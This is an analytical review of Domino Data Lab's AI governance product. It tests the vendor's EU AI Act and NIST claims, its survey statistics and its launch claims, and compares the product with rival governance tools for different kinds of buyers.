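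IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser to companies that deploy high-risk systems, identifies "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception about these duties. Domino's customers could make the same mistake about their governance software. They can use it to track steps taken outside the software, for instance by requiring the signed declaration and the EU registration number as evidence in the last stage of a policy, but somebody has to sign the declaration and register the system first.

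On the white paper's landing page, Domino Data Lab promises to explain how its platform "ensures AI Act compliance". This is the strongest claim in Domino's material, and it doesn't hold up because the platform can't ensure compliance with duties that the customer performs outside it.

### The NIST brief, function by function

Domino was more careful when writing for government agencies. In its NIST brief, it concedes that without the right people and resources, "NIST cannot be fully operationalized with technology alone". It also advises agencies to adapt the framework to the maturity of their own governance. The advertising for Domino's AI Act white paper would have been more accurate with the same caveat about technology.

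The brief summarises the framework's four functions, then lists product features separately for data science leaders and for risk and compliance managers. It does not match the features to the functions.

Domino supports the Govern function most. NIST expects an organisation to keep an inventory of its AI systems, and Domino offers one, along with shared policies and named approvers. But the inventory won't include systems the agency uses outside Domino, such as a chatbot that a department bought elsewhere, unless somebody adds them. The agency's leaders still have to set its risk tolerance.

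For the Map function, Domino supplies templates and a place to write the answers. The difficult part is finding out who could be harmed, which may require talking to people outside the agency. The brief reproduces NIST's picture of the AI lifecycle, whose last stage includes people affected by a system who seek remedies and defend their rights. The features listed in the brief serve builders, reviewers and managers, but not those affected people.

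The Measure function suits a platform that runs tests and monitors models, at least for risks a team can quantify. The brief overstates the automation, though. It describes policies as "automatically enforced using scripts", and Domino Data Lab's *Support the NIST AI RMF with Domino Governance* advertises "autonomous policy enforcement", but in the product a person still decides what happens after a failed metrics check.

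The brief wrongly defines the Manage function as allocating resources "to regularly map and measure risks". Mapping and measuring are the two previous functions, and Manage covers responding to the risks found in them. Domino's findings, due dates and gates help with that response, so the brief understates the product's usefulness here. The agency still has to plan for incidents and tell the people affected.

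The brief's chart of rules is also partly out of date. It includes the White House executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew the same year.

### What the surveys can show

Domino released its best-known survey, *97% of AI Leaders Commit to Responsible AI*, on 19 September 2024, less than three weeks before it announced its own governance platform, Domino Governance. Of the 117 AI leaders surveyed, 97% came from organisations with goals for responsible AI, 48% cited a lack of resources as the biggest barrier to governance, and 44% said their companies were deploying governance platforms.

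Domino ran the survey itself and didn't explain in the announcement how it found the respondents. Even with a random sample of 117, the margin of error on the 48% would be about nine percentage points either way. If the respondents were mostly Domino's customers and contacts, the error could be much larger, and nobody could calculate it. The 97% is also less impressive than it sounds, because setting a goal takes little effort.

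The documents describe the survey results inconsistently. In the press release, 34% of respondents were "reporting increased operational expenses" because of errors in poorly governed AI. Domino Data Lab's *What AI leaders really think about responsible AI governance* (2024), published for the same survey, describes the 34% as worried about potential costs. A buyer building a business case needs to know whether these organisations had lost money or feared they might. The NIST brief uses the survey's 48% figure to illustrate a claim that "most government agencies" are underprepared, but 48% is less than half, and Domino doesn't present the survey as one of government agencies.

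Domino commissioned the research firm BARC to run a larger survey of 278 AI leaders worldwide. According to Domino Data Lab's *Survey reveals AI's real-world priorities* (2024), 95% faced a "governance remodel or reboot". But about two thirds of that group, or 65% of all respondents, needed only to add processes to their existing framework. Another 18% of respondents planned to rewrite their framework, and 12% planned to replace it.

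Domino also suggests that the AI Act may explain why 16% of respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa planned to replace their framework, compared with 9% in North America. The post gives no regional sample sizes. If each region had half of the 278 respondents, those percentages would represent roughly 22 and 13 people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

BARC polled more than 300 executives for the next edition, Domino Data Lab's *New Survey Reveals Enterprise AI Breakthroughs Advancing* (2025), and 66% named integrated governance as a capability they required. Domino Data Lab's data sheet *Domino for governance* states that the same percentage "say they're implementing" it. Requiring a system is different from implementing one, and the difference matters more here because Domino sells such systems.

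Domino Data Lab's *New Industry Study Reveals Chief Data and Analytics Officers Lack the Resources* (2023) had already reported a similar shortage of resources among 100 data executives, when the company was still selling itself as an MLOps provider. The complaint may well be real. These surveys can reasonably suggest problems to ask one's own staff about, but they can't establish how common the problems are across the market, or that buying governance software solves them.

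## Comparing Domino with other AI governance software

The research firm Gartner, quoted by the vendor Holistic AI, says more than 100 vendors market AI governance features, but few of their products meet all the needs of a large organisation. The products differ most in where they start. Domino starts with the models a company builds, while many of its competitors start with a list of all the AI the company uses, including AI it has bought.

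### Three kinds of product

Domino, Dataiku and DataRobot all sell platforms for building models, with governance features added. The model, its code and its data are already on the platform, so the software can collect technical evidence automatically and block the deployment of unapproved models. An administrator has to turn this block on, though. DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies* explains how to require approval to deploy, replace or delete a model, but DataRobot's *Governance* notes that none is required by default. By default, Dataiku deploys without checking for a sign-off, according to its *Governance features*. Domino blocks only work that has a gating policy attached.

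These platforms have less control over AI that runs elsewhere. Domino Data Lab's product page, *AI governance built in, not bolted on*, promises to "enforce policies everywhere", but the features it lists for outside models are declaring them and tracking their compliance. A Domino gate can't block a model on someone else's servers. Dataiku's *Govern AI everywhere* advertises managing agents outside Dataiku. DataRobot's *AI Governance* offers to monitor and moderate any model, agent or application after the customer adds two lines of code, but customers usually can't add code to recruitment software they rent.

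OneTrust began in privacy compliance and ServiceNow in IT management. Both design their AI products to find AI that the governance team may not know about. OneTrust's *Runtime Controls* describes how its software searches a company's Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts for models, agents and datasets. The software can then block access to a sensitive dataset or redact personal data from a prompt. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* list connectors for the same clouds and for services such as Salesforce. They also list a kill switch that deactivates agents on some outside platforms.

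A suite that finds a model through a cloud account is less likely to have a record of how a data scientist cleaned the training data. OneTrust's *Operationalize EU AI Act Continuous Monitoring and Enforcement* therefore presents its product as a complement to MLOps platforms. OneTrust overstates the difference when it adds that MLOps tools "do not enforce governance, document decisions, or generate regulatory evidence", since Domino and Dataiku do all three to some extent.

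Credo AI, IBM's watsonx.governance and Modulos are dedicated governance tools organised around a use case and the rules that apply to it. Credo AI has a portal where suppliers must show that their systems meet the customer's requirements, which helps with bought-in AI because the supplier holds most of the evidence. IBM's *Completing an applicability assessment* describes a questionnaire that places a use case in one of four EU AI Act categories, from prohibited to minimal risk. Modulos' *EU AI Act compliance, one AI system at a time* divides the Act's requirements into 132 controls, each with an owner and evidence. Some 102 of the controls also map to at least one other framework, so a company that already follows the NIST framework has done part of the work.

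### Six products on the same questions

Public material on the EU AI Act varies a lot between vendors. Dataiku's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives a full walkthrough of the company's templates, while ServiceNow's *Assessment templates reference* describes what each template is for. IBM's *What the EU AI Act means for you and how to prepare* (2024) matches product features to the Act.

| Product | Where rules apply | Bought-in AI and outside models | What sets the risk tier | Public EU AI Act content | Controls on a running system | Records for an auditor |
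|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino Data Lab | Deployment of apps, agents and endpoints on Domino | Tracks outside models but can't block them | The customer's own rule | Guides; blog post matching features to the Act | Drift alerts; approval check on restart | Evidence notebook; audit trail as a spreadsheet |
| Dataiku | Deployment, if the administrator turns on blocking | Manages agents inside and outside Dataiku | Questionnaire based on the Act; user confirms | Walkthrough of high-risk templates | Monitoring after deployment | Technical file based on Annex IV |
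| DataRobot | Deployment, replacement or deletion, if a policy requires approval | Covers AI to which the customer can add code | The user picks an importance level | List of laws that its compliance documents cover | Moderation of inputs and outputs | Compliance documents; approval log |
| ServiceNow | Review workflows; agents in use | Finds AI in outside clouds and services | Assessment questionnaires | Descriptions of classification, conformity and fundamental-rights templates | Kill switch for some agents | Assessments, controls and attestations |
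| IBM watsonx.governance | Review of each use case | Covers models on Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms | Questionnaire with the Act's four categories | Feature list; instructions for the questionnaire | Monitoring of accuracy, drift and bias | Factsheets |
| Modulos | Controls that each have an owner | Covers systems built on licensed models | The user sets the role and risk class | Guide with the amended dates | A failed test reopens the linked controls | Dated evidence; activity log |

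Like Domino's sample risk tier, DataRobot's importance level can be low for a system that is high-risk under the Act. Users choose Critical, High, Moderate or Low based on factors such as the number of predictions and the financial impact. A model that ranks 50 job applicants a year could therefore be rated Low, although the Act classifies it as high-risk. The IBM and Dataiku questionnaires do include questions about the law.

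Templates also need updating when the law changes. ServiceNow aims to deliver software updates for major regulatory changes within 18 months. An update for the July 2026 amendment could therefore arrive in January 2028, after the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems begin. ServiceNow generally delivers updates faster when they need no software changes.

Modulos has already changed its dates. It also reports that the presumption of conformity under EN 18286, the quality-management standard, has applied since 14 October 2026.

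A buyer should ask each vendor for a sample export of its records and try opening it without the vendor's software, because the duty to keep technical documentation may outlast the contract.

### Dataiku's EU AI Act templates

Dataiku's templates cover several duties missing from Domino's blog post, and the process starts before anyone builds a model. The employer with the applicant-ranking model would first state whether it will use the model in the EU and whether the model meets the Act's definition of an AI system. After describing the intended purpose, the employer would check the banned practices, then the Annex III uses, then the product-safety laws. It would classify the model as high-risk at the Annex III step.

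The user confirms the tier, lists risks from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and asks an approver for permission to start the project. Further templates cover the training data, testing, human oversight and monitoring. At the end, Dataiku directs the employer to the appropriate conformity assessment and prompts for the declaration of conformity, CE marking, EU registration and any fundamental-rights assessment. The technical documentation has its own sign-off.

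Dataiku's templates cover only the high-risk tier. It tells customers to write their own for limited and minimal risk, because applying the high-risk duties to those systems is voluntary. But the Act's transparency duties are mandatory. A company with a customer chatbot would find some questions about limited risk in the first template, but would have to design the rest of the process itself.

The walkthrough also doesn't mention the Article 6(3) exemption, so an employer whose tool only rearranges CVs could go through the full high-risk process unnecessarily. It gives an outdated date, August 2026, for the high-risk duties. Its statement that the final sign-off "gates deployments" is true only if the administrator has changed Dataiku's default setting.

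Dataiku states in its legal disclaimer that the templates aren't legal advice and that it doesn't guarantee their accuracy or completeness. It rejects liability for decisions based on them and strongly recommends consulting a legal expert. ServiceNow and OneTrust also say they don't guarantee compliance.

### Domino's launch claims

In October 2024, Domino Data Lab called Domino Governance "the first solution to embed AI governance within the data science workflow". Dataiku had done this almost three years earlier with version 10, announced on 30 November 2021 (Dataiku, 2021). Darnell described templates that divide a project into stages, with a risk assessment and a sign-off before production, in *Delivering AI Governance for New Roles With Dataiku 10*. Darnell ran product marketing at Dataiku, but VentureBeat's *Dataiku releases new version of unified AI platform for machine learning* also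 reported that managers had to sign off before a team deployed new models.

DataRobot had an approval workflow by then too. DataRobot's *v7.1 MLOps* mentions using it to prevent accidental deletion of monitoring data, and *Version 7.1.x* (2021) dates that release to 14 June 2021. Domino may have meant something narrower, such as running automated evidence checks where data scientists write their code, but it didn't say so in the announcement. Its AI Act template wasn't the first either, since Credo AI offered a set of requirements based on the draft Act in October 2023.

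Domino also claimed that "only" its product let customers create and edit policies without mandatory professional services. That is false today, because DataRobot's administrators can create, edit, pause and delete approval policies from a settings page, though current documentation is weaker evidence about whether it was false in October 2024. Domino may still have an advantage over Dataiku, whose account team helps install the AI Act templates. Dataiku's *Sign-offs in workflows of Govern items* explains that customising sign-offs needs an advanced licence, but that is different from requiring professional services.

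In 2025, Domino Data Lab described itself as "the only platform" that combines policies, a model registry and documentation. Dataiku 10 had all three.

#### The 70% estimate

Domino's most quoted claim is that Domino Governance shortens the governed model lifecycle, the time to build a model and get it through review. The announcement gives the saving as "up to 70%" in its subheading and "an estimated 70%" in its text, while Domino Data Lab's *Introducing Domino Governance* gives it as 70% with no qualifier. The announcement attributes the saving to removing months of validation after development, but gives no sample, baseline or method.

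The figure is hard to reconcile with Domino's own description of the problem. According to the announcement, models can take twice as long to validate as to build. If building takes three months and validation takes six, eliminating validation would save 67% of the total time. The unnamed customer that Ahmet Gyger described, with three months of building and seven of review, would save exactly 70% by eliminating review, though Domino doesn't link its estimate to that customer. In either case, a saving this large leaves almost no time to read the evidence unless development also gets much faster.

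A second 70% figure appeared in 2025, when Computer Weekly's *Reversing the A to Z of fragmented AI, Domino adds Zero-to-AI* reported Domino's claim to cut audit preparation time by that much. Domino Data Lab (2026) repeated the claim. On its governance page, Domino promises a reduction "from weeks to minutes", but a 70% cut would only shorten ten working days to three, so the two claims can't describe the same saving.

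Schulman and Yi report in *AI Governance with Domino Data Lab on AWS* that the US Navy cut the time to deploy models from six months to two weeks. This is the best-known result from a named customer, but it concerns the Domino platform as a whole. Schulman worked in marketing at Domino, and Yi worked for Amazon Web Services, which hosts the Navy's installation. Their article appeared around the launch of Domino Governance, too early to credit that product with the improvement.

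IBM's customer evidence isn't much better. IBM credits watsonx.governance with a 150% increase in "operational efficiency" at Infosys, an IT services company with more than 2,700 AI use cases. A buyer would have to ask what IBM counted as efficiency. A more useful reference for Domino would be a customer that can show how long it took to review models of similar difficulty before and after adopting Domino Governance.

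### Analyst reports and user ratings

Much of the analyst evidence reaches buyers through the vendors. Domino offers a report by 451 Research, part of S&P Global Market Intelligence, to people who fill in a form. Domino doesn't say on the download page, Domino Data Lab's *Turn governance complexities into a swift, dependable process with Domino*, whether it paid for the report. It calls Domino Governance an "add-on" there, so a buyer should check that a quoted price includes it. Domino also quotes praise from the chief executive of BARC US in its launch announcement. This isn't an independent endorsement, because Domino had commissioned its AI governance survey from BARC.

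Domino also distributes a 2026 Gartner report that names it a "Visionary" among 19 vendors. The report compares data science and machine learning platforms, not AI governance software. It names Dataiku (2026) and DataRobot "Leaders." According to Domino Data Lab (2026), Visionaries understand where the market is going but lack recognition as complete platforms. Domino adds that governance was among its highest-scoring capabilities in a companion report. That compares Domino's capabilities only with each other, so a competitor may have scored higher on governance.

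Gartner assesses governance products separately, in *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), which covers 13 vendors, including IBM, OneTrust, ServiceNow and Credo AI, but not Domino, Dataiku or DataRobot. Gartner's definition of the category, in *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, may help explain the omissions. It requires automated enforcement while AI is running and an inventory that includes purchased services that contain AI, whereas Domino's gates act at deployment. Modulos isn't among the 13 either, so absence doesn't show that a product is bad. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* offers a free copy of the governance report that names IBM a Leader, also in exchange for a completed form.

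Users rate Domino highly, but few have rated it as governance software. On Gartner's review site, it averaged 4.6 out of 5 from 134 ratings as a data science platform in April 2026. As an AI governance platform, it averages 5 from four ratings, and one more rating of 3 would lower that to 4.6. OneTrust has seven ratings in that category, IBM two and ServiceNow one, which is too few to rank the products by score.

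### Which buyers Domino suits

Domino suits a bank that builds credit models on the platform and has a separate team to validate them. The validators can see the code and data behind each model, and a gate can block deployment until they approve. Drug companies and defence agencies that build their own models have similar reasons to choose it, particularly if they need to work on networks cut off from the internet. A US bank should ask which guidance Domino's policy templates follow, because Domino's governance page still cites SR 11-7 while its June 2026 blog post refers to SR 26-2.

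The case for Domino is weaker for a company already using Dataiku or DataRobot. Both have approval workflows, and moving every model to Domino would probably cost more than configuring the existing platform properly.

Domino is a poor fit for a company that mostly buys AI. A retailer, for example, might rent recruitment software, use a supplier's chatbot and give its staff an AI assistant. It would need to find these systems, get instructions and evidence from the suppliers, and carry out its own duties as a deployer. OneTrust or ServiceNow would help more with finding the systems, and Credo AI with collecting suppliers' evidence. With Domino, the retailer would be paying for a model-building platform that hardly anyone there would use.

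A large bank may need both kinds of software, because it builds credit models and also buys recruitment tools. Domino can connect to other risk and compliance systems through an API. A bank that uses both should decide which system holds the official inventory, or it may end up with two risk tiers for the same model. Before signing a contract, it could ask each vendor to demonstrate its software on one model the bank built and one tool it bought. During the demonstration, it could try to deploy an unapproved version of the model, then ask its auditors whether they could use the resulting records.
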